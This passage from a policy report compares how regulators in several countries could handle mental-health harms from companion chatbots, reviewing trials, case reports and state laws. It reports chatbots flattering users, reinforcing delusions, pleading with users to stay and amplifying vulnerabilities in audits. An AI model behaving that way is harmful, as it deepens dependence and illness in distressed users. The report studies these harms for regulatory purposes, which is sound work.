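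It is less clear whether "injury" includes mental injury. The recall power does not expressly limit the word to physical injury. But where the Competition and Consumer Act 2010, which contains the Consumer Law, limits damages for personal injury, it includes mental impairment in that term only if it amounts to a "recognised psychiatric illness". A court might apply the same test to recalls, which would cover severe depression but not ordinary loneliness. No Australian recall of a chatbot for causing mental illness is publicly known, so a court has not had to decide.

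The reporting rules are narrower than the recall power. A supplier must notify the government within two days of learning that its product may have caused a death or a "serious injury or illness", but Parliament defined that phrase as an "acute physical injury or illness" that requires medical treatment, and excluded disorders and ailments. A company would have to report a suicide that its chatbot may have caused, but probably not a user's admission to hospital with psychosis, even if that illness could justify a recall. The ACCC might therefore lack the reports it needed to justify one.

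The ACCC can also sue over misleading or unconscionable conduct, whether the chatbot counts as a good or a service. Like the FTC's deception power, this power would be most useful against a company that promised safeguards it did not have.

### The eSafety Commissioner

Of the regulators in these three countries, Australia's eSafety Commissioner has acted most directly on companion chatbots. Under the Online Safety Act 2021, industry groups draft codes of practice, which become enforceable when the Commissioner registers them. eSafety's *New industry codes seek to take on AI chatbots that encourage suicide* announced six codes that together cover generative AI services, companion chatbots, app stores and several other types of business. They took effect on 9 March 2026, according to Bird & Bird's *Digital Duty of Care* (2025).

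The codes are meant to protect children from sexual material and from content that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. Companies must also provide appropriate crisis and mental health information. eSafety warns that a company that disobeys a direction to comply risks a civil penalty of up to A$49.5 million. eSafety does not have to show that the chatbot is a medical device or that it made a particular child ill.

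The Commissioner began questioning companies before these codes took effect. In October 2025, eSafety sent legal notices to the makers of Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI, asking how they protected children from sexual conversations, suicidal ideation and self-harm. Schools had reported that children as young as 13 were spending up to five hours a day with chatbots, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The Commissioner left out OpenAI because the inquiry focused on companion services and no industry code would cover ChatGPT until March 2026.

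The notices enforced Australia's Basic Online Safety Expectations. eSafety's *Responses to transparency notices* explains that companies that do not respond can face civil penalties, and that the regulator can publish summaries of their answers. It published its summary in March 2026, five months after sending the notices. CADE's *Australia regulator warns AI companions pose risks to children online* reports that eSafety found most of the services relied on users to state their own age, and many had no effective protection against sexually explicit content.

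By then, some of the companies had changed their services. Character.AI introduced age checks for Australian users in early 2026 and removed the chat function from its under-18s service. Chub AI blocked access from Australia. eSafety regards these changes as positive. They came much sooner than any public result from the FTC's study, which began a month before the Australian notices. But eSafety was not the only source of pressure on Character.AI, which was also facing lawsuits in the United States over the deaths of teenagers. The changes show that fewer Australian children could use these services, but not whether fewer became ill.

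The main weakness of the Australian approach is that it mostly covers children and particular kinds of harmful material. The codes would do little to help an adult who stops seeing friends because a chatbot is always available, or one who comes to believe that a chatbot is a god.

### How Canada defines a dangerous product

In Canada, a single department, Health Canada, regulates both medical devices and consumer products, under separate statutes. According to the Government of Canada's *Canada Consumer Product Safety Act Quick Reference Guide*, Parliament excluded medical devices from the product safety statute, as the US Congress did. Because Health Canada administers both laws, it could examine a chatbot under each of them without having to agree with another agency on which of them was responsible for the product.

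Health Canada's *Industry Guidance* quotes the Act's definition of a "consumer product" as one that "may reasonably be expected to be obtained by an individual" for non-commercial purposes. The definition includes the product's components and packaging. It does not mention the maker's claims, and people obtain companion apps for non-commercial use.

Canadian law also defines harm broadly. The *Canada Consumer Product Safety Act* (2010), in Justice Canada's official text, defines a "danger to human health or safety" as an "unreasonable hazard" from normal or foreseeable use that may reasonably be expected to kill someone or have "an adverse effect on that individual's health". Injury is only one example of such an effect. The effect need not be immediate, and the definition expressly includes exposure that could have a "chronic adverse effect on human health". This wording suits depression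 that develops over months of conversation much better than the American phrase "risk of injury" does.

The hazard must still be unreasonable, which leaves room to consider a chatbot's benefits and how easily its maker could have made it safer. Legislators also recognised in the preamble that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible harm. A preamble creates no powers, but Health Canada could cite it if a company argued that nobody had proved that chatbots cause psychosis.

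It is unclear whether a chatbot is a "product" under the Act, which does not define that word or mention software in its definition of a consumer product. An app might qualify, because users obtain it from a store as they would a board game. But the Act's references to packaging, imports and storage suggest that Parliament was thinking of physical objects. Someone who uses a chatbot through a website arguably obtains only access to a service. Canadian courts have not settled the question, and no order under the Act against a standalone chatbot is publicly known. An AI toy is a much easier case, as it is for the CPSC.

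If Health Canada did treat a chatbot as a product, it would have strong powers. It can order a recall if it believes on reasonable grounds that a product is a danger. It can also order the manufacturer to run tests or studies, which might be more useful here because the company controls the conversation records. The Government of Canada's *Frequently Asked Questions for the Canada Consumer Product Safety Act* recommends testing a representative sample of a product. For a chatbot, that sample ought to consist of conversations, including long ones with distressed people.

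A company must tell Health Canada within two days of learning of an incident that caused, or could reasonably have been expected to cause, a death or "serious adverse effects" on health. Unlike the Australian definition, this wording is not limited to physical illness. A psychotic episode would probably qualify, and so might a suicide attempt that a relative stopped.

### Health Canada's rules for medical software

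Canada's Food and Drugs Act covers devices "manufactured, sold or represented for use in" diagnosing, treating, mitigating or preventing a disease, a disorder "or any of their symptoms". An app for panic attacks could therefore be a device even if its maker never mentioned panic disorder. Because the definition includes the word "manufactured", Health Canada could argue that a product's design counts as well as its advertising, but a companion chatbot built for friendship would still be hard to fit into the definition.

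In its 2019 guidance, Health Canada says that software for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle, such as a general wellness app, is not a medical device. If software is a medical device, its class depends mainly on how serious the patient's condition is and how much the treatment decision depends on the software's output. A chatbot that told suicidal patients whether to seek help would rank higher than one that reminded people with mild anxiety to practise their breathing. Devices in Class II and above need a licence before sale.

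Canada has no established online safety regulator for chatbots that fall outside both statutes. The government proposed a Digital Safety Commission in 2024, but the bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. The bill was mainly about social media, so it might well not have covered private companion chatbots.

### Claims, categories and design

The table shows whether each type of law could cover a companion chatbot whose maker makes no medical claim.

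| Country | Medical device law | General product safety law | Online safety law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | MHRA: no, unless other evidence implies a medical purpose | OPSS: probably not as an app; possibly as part of a physical product | Ofcom: only with certain functions, until new regulations cover more chatbots for illegal content |
| Australia | TGA: no | ACCC: possibly, if the software counts as goods and mental illness as injury | eSafety: yes, mainly to protect children |
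| Canada | Health Canada: no | Health Canada: possibly, if software counts as a product | No established regulator |

In all three countries, duties under medical device law depend mostly on what a company claims about its product, so a company can avoid them by wording those claims carefully. The MHRA makes this harder than the other two regulators do because it looks at how people use a product, but a British court might not let it go as far as its own example suggests.

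A maker's duty under product safety law depends on whether its product fits a legal category, and much less on what the maker promises. Australia's category is the most favourable to a regulator because it explicitly includes software, while Britain's 2025 Act is the least favourable because it requires a tangible item. A company can affect whether the law covers its chatbot by choosing whether the model runs on the user's phone or on a server.

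Online safety law depends more on how a service works, but the features that matter differ between Britain and Australia. Ofcom's current remit can depend on whether a chatbot searches the web or lets users share its replies. A company could take its chatbot outside that remit by removing those functions, without making it any safer for a lonely user. Australia's codes explicitly cover companion chatbots, so a company could not avoid them by removing a search function.

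Neither country yet has a general rule against the design features that worry people most, such as constant agreement or pleading with users to stay. Britain's planned rule on breaks for under-18s comes closest. If ministers draft it broadly, it would apply regardless of what the maker claimed or where the model ran, and Ofcom could check compliance without judging what the chatbot said.

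## What the research on harm shows, and whether it would satisfy each regulator

Ofcom could enforce a rule on breaks without proving that chatbots make anyone ill. Most of the other powers covered so far require some evidence of harm. Researchers have run several good trials on loneliness and attachment, which found mostly small effects. They have little beyond case reports on psychosis and suicide, the injuries that would give a regulator its strongest case.

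*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) screened 3,137 articles and kept 119. Thirty-six of these were about dependence, but only seven dealt specifically with delusions or psychosis.

### Case reports and court filings

*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed he was receiving coded messages through online media. Doctors diagnosed psychosis and prescribed an antipsychotic. Six weeks later he had improved little and had begun spending most evenings alone with an AI chatbot. The chatbot may have kept his delusions going, or he may have talked to it so much because the drug wasn't working. In another case report, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the clinicians judged the chatbot to be one of several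 interacting factors and not the primary cause.

A literature review, *The Parallel Consultation*, concludes that reports of individual cases can suggest how a chatbot might reinforce a delusion but cannot establish that it causes or worsens psychosis. That is true of any single case, but chatbot cases have an advantage over most others because the transcript, if it survives, records exactly what the chatbot told the patient and when. Court filings may quote the same transcripts, but lawyers choose which parts to quote.

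In the largest search for cases, psychiatrists in Denmark screened the health records of nearly 54,000 patients with mental illness. According to Aarhus University's *New research*, they found several cases in which chatbot use appeared to have done harm, mainly by worsening delusions. Futurism reported that 181 notes mentioned chatbots and that dozens of patients seemed to have got worse.

Those figures can't show how often chatbots harm the patients who use them. The 54,000 are all the patients whose records the team screened, whether or not they used chatbots, and a doctor would write about a chatbot only if the subject came up. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study of people seeking psychotherapy at a German hospital, reports that there are few estimates of chatbot use among patients. The Danish study is still good evidence that psychiatrists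 are seeing these cases.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

The most quoted figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025), which estimated the share of ChatGPT users who showed certain warning signs in a given week. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converted two of these rates into headcounts, based on 800 million weekly users. The last column below applies the same rates to the 1.2 billion users ChatGPT had by December 2026, which assumes the rates have not changed.

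| Possible sign in a given week | Share of users | Of 800 million | Of 1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

Some people belong in more than one row, so the rows do not add up to a total.

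To get these figures, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the warning signs, had clinicians review them, and used an automated system to flag matching conversations. The company admits that it had to accept some false positives. Because the signs are so rare, even a very accurate system can produce many of them. If, for illustration, it wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, that would be about 400,000 of 800 million users, or most of the 560,000 in the first row. The system will also miss people who are ill but never show it in what they type.

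OpenAI warned that the estimates might change materially as its methods improved. It does not appear to have published newer ones.

### Why these numbers do not measure harm

OpenAI's figures would look much the same if ChatGPT made its users worse, had no effect on them, or helped most of them. Distressed people seek out chatbots, just as they ring suicide helplines, so their distress doesn't show that the chatbot caused it. Something else, such as losing a job, can also make a person both depressed and more likely to spend the evening talking to a chatbot.

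Studies that follow the same people over time help a little, because they show what came first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. When Folk and Dunn measured loneliness with a single question, people who increased their social use of chatbots later became lonelier. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. The influence may run in both directions, but a finding that depends on the questionnaire is a weak basis for an order against a company, and the researchers urge caution.

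*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. How heavily people used chatbots at the start did not directly predict their later well-being. But heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and those who did reported slightly lower well-being, mainly because they spent less time with other people in person.

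This fits the theory that chatbots displace friends. However, the researchers measured chatbot use, time with other people and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so someone who became depressed, stopped going out and then turned to a chatbot would produce the same pattern. Nearly two-thirds of the original group did not complete the follow-up, and they may have differed from those who did. An earlier study from the same laboratory, described in Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), linked emotional support from AI companions with lower well-being among people who had few social contacts, but it is again unclear which came first.

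### What the trials found about chatbot design

Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start, apart from chance differences, so if one group ends up lonelier, its members' earlier troubles are unlikely to be the reason. The trials so far mostly compare one kind of chatbot with another.

The best-known of these studies is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). A team from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice with personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

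The differences between the groups were small and mixed. At the same level of daily use, people who used either voice ended up slightly less lonely than those who typed, with regression coefficients of −0.04 for the neutral voice and −0.03 for the engaging one. They were also less dependent (−0.07 and −0.11). People assigned to personal topics became slightly lonelier than those free to choose their topics (0.03) but less dependent (−0.06).

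News reports often cite another finding from this trial, that people who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier (0.03), more dependent (0.10) and less sociable (−0.05). The researchers did not assign people to long or short use, so this is another correlation. Participants averaged about five minutes a day, far less than the hours described in the lawsuits. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial could not show whether using it was better or worse than not using it.

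A larger British trial tested the defining feature of a companion chatbot, which is acting as if it wants a relationship with the user. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered the internal workings of an open model to make five versions, from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. Each of 2,028 adults talked to one version every weekday for four weeks.

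The warmer versions made people more attached. Users' sadness at the end of conversations and their wish for AI companionship in future were both about 6 points higher on a 100-point scale than with the colder versions. But the estimated effect of warmth on emotional health, a combined score for depression, anxiety and general well-being, was zero. The 95% confidence interval was 0.05 standard deviations either way, which makes a large average effect over four weeks very unlikely. People assigned to emotional topics finished with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

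Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who came to want the chatbot more but like it less over the month, a pattern that resembles early addiction. About 23% of participants showed it. One additional person developed the pattern for every 23 who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 when the conversations were also emotional. These numbers are worrying for companion app designers, but the pattern is not a diagnosis, and these users had not necessarily come to harm.

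Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of flattery in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They assigned 1,364 Americans to spend three weeks discussing personal matters with a chatbot that agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them, or to have no AI conversations. Those with the agreeable chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-life company at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. That difference falls far short of an illness, and they did not spend less time with other people. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three chatbots, and 55% wanted to continue with the agreeable one. This supports the concern that a company that trains its model on users' preferences will make it more flattering.

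### Trials that compare use with no use

*Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) noted in August that few studies had measured the effect of using a chatbot compared with not using one. In November, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) published a better test, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, half for two weeks and the rest for one day, and used a browser extension to block the services.

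The people who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely than the others, by 0.10 standard deviations. That would move a typical person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. They also saw more people in person. Two weeks after the trial, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Giving up AI had no significant effect on emotional state or broader psychological well-being.

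This trial is the best evidence that ordinary chatbot use causes social harm, but it has weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group. This could have skewed the comparison, though the result held when the researchers adjusted for it. Most participants used ChatGPT for work and other practical tasks, and only 3% of the conversation topics concerned relationships or personal reflection. The trial is therefore better evidence about people who stop asking colleagues for help than about people who confide in a chatbot.

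Other experiments found benefits. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues asked people to talk to a companion chatbot every day for a week and found that they felt less lonely after the conversations than before. Loneliness also fell over the week in the comparison group, perhaps because daily check-ins from researchers feel like attention. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, reports that the relief was comparable to that from talking to a human stranger. It also describes a study in which texting a randomly assigned person every day reduced loneliness more than texting an AI companion. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a six-week trial at several universities, students who used a wellness app called Flourish improved more than students on a waiting list, the same weak comparison as in the Therabot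 trial.

These findings are compatible with the null results. Kirk and colleagues found that the warm versions improved people's mood right after a conversation, but this effect shrank over the month and did not lead to better emotional health.

### Tests of how chatbots reply in a crisis

Testers can also put a dangerous message to a chatbot and score the reply. In October 2025, OpenAI reported the results of three sets of difficult conversations, scored automatically against its own guidelines:

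| Type of conversation | August 2025 version of GPT-5 | October 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 27% acceptable | 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% |

The improvement is probably real but smaller than it looks. OpenAI built its new tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases its existing models were getting wrong, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. An older model will score badly on a collection of its own mistakes, so almost any change to it will look like progress. Clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers from the October version than from GPT-4o, an older model, but two experts judging the same answer agreed only 71% to 77% of the time.

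The 9% failure rate on suicide comes from test cases that OpenAI chose because they were hard. The rate in ordinary use should be much lower, but nobody outside the company knows it. Multiplying 9% by the 1.2 million users a week who show suicidal intent gives 108,000 bad conversations a week, which is probably far too high.

Independent tests have had less encouraging results. Diel and colleagues conclude from studies with written test cases that chatbots often fall short of clinical standards. GMJ News' *AI Chatbots Show Persistent Safety Risks in Mental Health Support, Study Finds* (2026) reports an audit of 810 conversations in which chatbots frequently amplified users' psychological vulnerabilities. As of early December 2026, no independent scores for how the newest leading models handle crises are publicly known, and results from 2025 are a poor guide to them.

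A test of one reply may also miss the danger. Unlike most of this testing, *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* treats risk as building over days or weeks, with no single tipping point. OpenAI does test its models on long conversations, and estimates that its October 2025 models were more than 95% reliable in them. But one long conversation is different from a month of them, during which the user stops sleeping and mentions other people less and less.

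### What kind of study could settle the question

For loneliness and dependence, the existing study designs would mostly be adequate if researchers ran them for longer and with the right participants. Zhao and colleagues' method would be more informative among people who talk to a companion every night, but taking the companion away could distress them, so the team would need clinicians on hand. The comparison group should also have an activity, such as the word games used in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025).

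Psychosis and suicide are too rare for trials of this size to measure. If 2,000 people used a chatbot and none became psychotic, researchers could be 95% confident only that the true rate was below about 1 in 670. The EU's threshold for a serious risk is 1 in 1,000 for a long psychotic illness and 1 in 10,000 for a death. To rule out a death rate that high, researchers would need about 30,000 users and no deaths. If any users did die, researchers would have to separate deaths the chatbot caused from those that would have happened anyway.

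Only the chatbot companies have enough users to run a trial that could detect rare harms such as psychosis. When a company is about to release a less agreeable model, it could first give it to a randomly chosen half of its users and, with users' consent, compare hospital admissions between the halves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each half has 10 million people, of whom 2,000 would normally be admitted with psychosis during the study. If the older model causes one extra admission for every 50,000 users, the half still using it would have 200 more. Chance alone would produce a gap of more than about 130 only one time in 20, so the study would probably detect the effect. Nobody would get a riskier chatbot than they already had. The hard part would be linking chat accounts to medical records, because many users would refuse and those who agreed might not be typical.

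### Whether today's evidence meets each standard

The table assumes that the chatbot is within the regulator's remit, which is often disputed.

| Standard | Does today's evidence meet it? | What the regulator could do now |
|---|---|---|
| FDA: reasonable assurance before sale | No, and the maker has to supply it | Refuse to authorise the product |
| FTC: deception | Yes, if a claim is false; proof of illness is unnecessary | Bring a case |
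| FTC: unfairness | Not for chatbots in general; possibly for one feature at one company | Investigate |
| CPSC: substantial product hazard | Probably not | Collect reports |
| EU authorities: precaution | Yes, for modest measures | Demand the risk file; require warnings or design changes |
| EU authorities: serious risk | No | Estimate the missing probabilities |
| Health Canada: danger to health | Arguably | Order the maker to run studies |
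| eSafety: industry codes | Proof of injury is unnecessary | Enforce the codes |

The FDA would refuse to authorise a companion chatbot as a treatment for depression if the company submitted results like those of Kirk and colleagues, in which a month of conversations with a warm chatbot had no measurable benefit for emotional health. If the company sold the same chatbot as a friend, it would not have to prove a benefit before sale, and the lack of proof of harm would protect it from regulators afterwards.

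For an unfairness case, the FTC could not rely on the loneliness trials, because a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation is the kind of subjective harm that the agency's 1980 policy statement largely excludes. Psychosis and suicide are serious enough, and a few cases might suffice, as in the tractor case. But the cause of the burns in that case was not in doubt, whereas a chatbot's role in a psychosis or suicide is harder to prove. The FTC would therefore need transcripts, medical evidence and preferably the company's own records, for example showing that it knew its crisis safeguard failed in long conversations and left it unchanged. With that evidence, the FTC could act against one company without settling whether chatbots in general make people ill.

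Deception is easier to establish because a company's safety claims themselves need support. OpenAI said publicly that it had cut unsatisfactory replies by 65% to 80%. Nothing suggests that this is false, but the FTC could ask to see the data behind it and behind similar claims by other companies.

Even if the CPSC's leadership accepted that mental illness is an injury, the agency would have to wait for better evidence of risk. Repeated tests might establish a defect, such as a filter that stops working after an hour. But the agency would also have to show that the defect creates a substantial risk, and there is no good estimate of how many people bad replies hurt. If the CPSC or the FTC tried to restrict what chatbots say, the randomised trials would address the Supreme Court's objection in *Brown* that the evidence showed only correlation, but not its objection that the effects were small.

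A European authority is in a better position. It can draw on several randomised trials that found growing attachment or a small social harm, a large Danish search that found apparent cases of worsened psychosis, and tests in which chatbots reinforced users' vulnerabilities. A careful review of this work should count as the preliminary scientific evaluation that the precautionary principle requires. The authority could reasonably tell a company to analyse the risk of dependence, warn users about long conversations or stop its companion from pleading with them to stay.

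It could not easily justify a ban, because nobody knows how often a bad reply leads to an illness. The attachment that Kirk and colleagues measured is common enough, but it does not clearly count as even a minor injury on the EU's scale. An authority that used the AI Act's ban on manipulation would face the same gap in the evidence.

Health Canada's power to order studies may suit the present evidence best, if chatbots are products under Canadian law. The regulator could require a company to run something like the staggered release described above. An Australian minister only has to find that a product "may" cause injury, but would have trouble saying how likely it was to cause a recognised psychiatric illness. Australia's eSafety and Britain's Ofcom can act sooner because they only have to check whether a company has the required safeguards.

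### What incident reports would add

A register of incidents would not give a regulator the rate of harm, because nobody knows how many cases go unreported, and publicity can double the number of reports in a month even when the number of injuries hasn't changed. But it could show patterns that trials of 2,000 people cannot, such as several users of the same companion app going into hospital with the same belief. Reports would be particularly useful if they recorded the version of the model, because a company can change its chatbot for everyone overnight while its users stay much the same. If reports of delusions tripled in the fortnight after an update and fell when the company reversed it, a change in who was using the chatbot would be a poor explanation.

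Reports of psychological harm from chatbots are scattered, and the companies hold the records of the conversations. Medical device regulators, the CPSC and the EU's product safety authorities each have a reporting channel, but a chatbot may fall outside all of them.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents, but its one entry on the Danish study shows that the monitor falls far short of a medical register. The entry, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), has an AI-generated summary, and the OECD warns users not to treat the site's contents as its official view. To explain why the story counts as an incident, the entry states that chatbot use "directly led to" worse mental health and suicides. The Danish researchers had written only that chatbots appeared to have had negative consequences.

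A regulator could learn more by asking the companies for figures they already collect. OpenAI has shown that it can estimate the share of users with signs of psychosis or suicidal intent each week. If OpenAI and its competitors had to report those shares for every model version, using the same definitions, an agency could see whether the shares rose after a new release and would know how many people had used that release.

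## Where chatbots without medical claims fall between regulators, and who might cover them

An agency can demand figures like these only from companies it has authority over. The FTC has authority over nearly every chatbot company, but the regulators that specialise in unsafe products have a much weaker legal case for regulating the chatbots most people confide in.

### Four products under every regime

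Suppose four companies license the same language model and run it on their own servers. One sells a general-purpose chatbot with web search, which some customers use for comfort. The other three sell a companion chatbot, a wellness app advertised only for everyday stress, and a therapy chatbot for major depression. In the table, "in" means that the regulator's rules apply, not that it has the evidence to win a case.

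| Regulator or law | Deciding test | General-purpose chatbot | Companion | Stress-relief app | Therapy chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: FDA | What the maker intends the product to do | Disputed | Disputed | Out | In |
| US: CPSC | Whether it is an "article" and mental illness an injury | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Out |
| US: FTC | Whether a business acted deceptively or unfairly | In | In | In | In |
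| EU: product safety (GPSR) | Whether a hosted chatbot is an "item" or a service | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Mostly out |
| EU: medical devices (MDR) | The purpose the maker states | Out | Out | Out | In |
| EU: AI Act | Whether it is an AI system | In | In | In | In |
| Britain: MHRA | Medical purpose, judged partly by actual use | Out | Out | Disputed | In |
| Britain: OPSS | Whether it is a product or the provider's own equipment | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Mostly out |
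| Britain: Ofcom | Whether it offers search, sharing or pornography | In | In only if users can share content | Out | Out |
| Australia: TGA | The purpose the supplier states | Out | Out | Out | Disputed |
| Australia: ACCC safety powers | Whether it counts as goods and mental illness as injury | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |
| Australia: eSafety | Whether an industry code covers the service | In | In | Probably in | Probably in |
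| Canada: medical devices | What the product is made, sold or represented for | Out | Out | Out | In |
| Canada: consumer products | Whether hosted software is a "product" | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Out |

Most of the disputes are about hosted software. The CPSC, the EU's product safety authorities, OPSS, the ACCC and Health Canada would each have to show that a model on a company's server is a product, not a service. OpenAI is contesting a similar point in three damages suits over the shooting at Florida State University. It told a federal court that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. A ruling in those cases would not bind any safety regulator, but a company resisting a recall would cite it.

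The CPSC and the ACCC would also have to show that mental illness is an injury, which is probably easier under Australian law.

The disputed cells for the FDA depend on how much a maker's knowledge of its users' illness proves about its intent, which is probably too little to make either product a device. The stress-relief app is outside the FDA's remit only while it stays unconnected with disease. In Britain, recommendations from health professionals could make the same app a device, at least in the MHRA's view of the law. In Australia, the therapy chatbot could instead escape regulation by the TGA, because its maker could claim the exclusion for tools that follow clinical guidelines.

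The FTC Act and the AI Act cover all four products, but the FTC can act only on a false claim or a substantial injury, and the AI Act's bans apply only to manipulation or exploitation. A companion chatbot that simply agreed with its users every night for months might break neither law if its maker described it honestly. Only the therapy chatbot normally needs an outside body's approval before sale, and it may not need it in Great Britain or Australia.

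### What a company gains by dropping a medical claim

In the United States, the rules for a company selling a chatbot to depressed adults depend on how it describes the product in app stores. If the description says "treats depression", the company will probably need a controlled trial, a quality system and an FDA decision before selling it. The company must then report serious injuries and get the FDA's agreement to major changes in the model. If the description instead says "someone to talk to, day or night", the company can start selling the same day, even though the same depressed people may download the chatbot and have the same conversations with it.

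Woebot, one of the best-known therapy chatbots, mostly gave replies that people had written in advance. Its maker closed the app in June 2025, and its founder, Alison Darcy, told the health news site STAT that this was largely because of the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. Former users could still take the same problems to ChatGPT, which the FDA had never reviewed.

Some companies still have good reasons to make a medical claim, because doctors are more likely to recommend an authorised treatment and insurers are more likely to pay for one. The incentive to drop the claim is therefore strongest for companies whose apps rely on monthly subscriptions. Makers of general-purpose chatbots make no such claim and don't need to, because people confide in their products without advertising that encourages it.

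The same incentive could discourage research. A company that measures whether its companion chatbot relieves depression may be creating evidence that it intends the chatbot to treat depression. The FDA could reduce this risk by stating that it will not use safety studies as evidence of intended use, much as it already does with safety warnings.

### State laws on companions and AI therapy

Some American states have begun to write rules that don't depend on the FDA's definition of a device. California and New York regulate companion chatbots, while Illinois, Nevada and Utah regulate AI that provides or appears to provide mental health care.

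| Law | In force since | Main duties | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | 5 November 2025 | Detect suicidal messages and refer users to crisis services; remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a person | Attorney general, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day |
| California's SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Publish and follow a protocol on suicidal users; disclose that the chatbot is an AI where people might be misled; remind known minors every three hours to take a break | Injured users, who can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
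| Utah's HB 452 | 7 May 2025 | Disclose that a mental health chatbot is an AI; follow limits on advertising and on selling users' data | Consumer protection division, with fines of up to $2,500 per violation |
| Nevada's AB 406 | 1 July 2025 | Do not represent AI as able to provide mental health care | State health officials, with penalties of up to $15,000 |
| Illinois' therapy law | August 2025 | Do not offer therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it | Professional licensing department, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation |

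California's definition covers a chatbot that is "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. The definition depends on what the software can do, so ChatGPT arguably qualifies, and a maker can't avoid it by calling its product a general assistant. New York's definition is a little narrower because its criteria include asking unprompted questions about the user's emotions, which a general-purpose chatbot may not do.

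The duties are modest. From July 2027, companies covered by SB 243 must also report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how often they referred users to crisis services. The state would have this count for the first time, but a rise in referrals could mean more distress or better detection. Neither law restricts flattery. A reminder every three hours that a chatbot is an AI will probably not change much for someone who has been in love with it for a year, because they already know.

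The therapy laws could strengthen the incentive to avoid medical language. Illinois bans a chatbot called a therapist, but the same chatbot sold as a friend may be lawful unless the state decides it provides therapy. Utah's law is harder to avoid because it also covers chatbots that a reasonable person would believe can provide therapy, whatever the maker claims. A maker might challenge the Illinois ban under *Chiles v. Salazar*, though the state could reply that the ban restricts who may offer therapy, not which opinions a therapist may express.

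More state laws may follow. In June 2026, New York's legislature passed a bill to bar companies from offering companion chatbots to anyone under 18, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation, but it still needed the governor's approval (Tech Times, *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids*, 2026). In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbots by August. Ambrose, who writes for the technology think tank ITIF, warns that a patchwork of state laws would complicate compliance and do little to protect children.

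### The states' suits against OpenAI

State attorneys general can already sue under their states' consumer protection statutes, without new chatbot laws. Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI, on 1 June 2026. Its ten-count suit also seeks to hold the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable, according to Tech Times' *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as States Open New Front* (2026).

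A federal judge later sent the case back to state court (Dickerson 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). In late September, Florida's attorney general asked the court to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without guardrails from third parties (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). Those requests go further than any American safety agency has gone. Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, thinks the suit will probably guide other plaintiffs and show legislators which practices they might prohibit, even if Florida loses.

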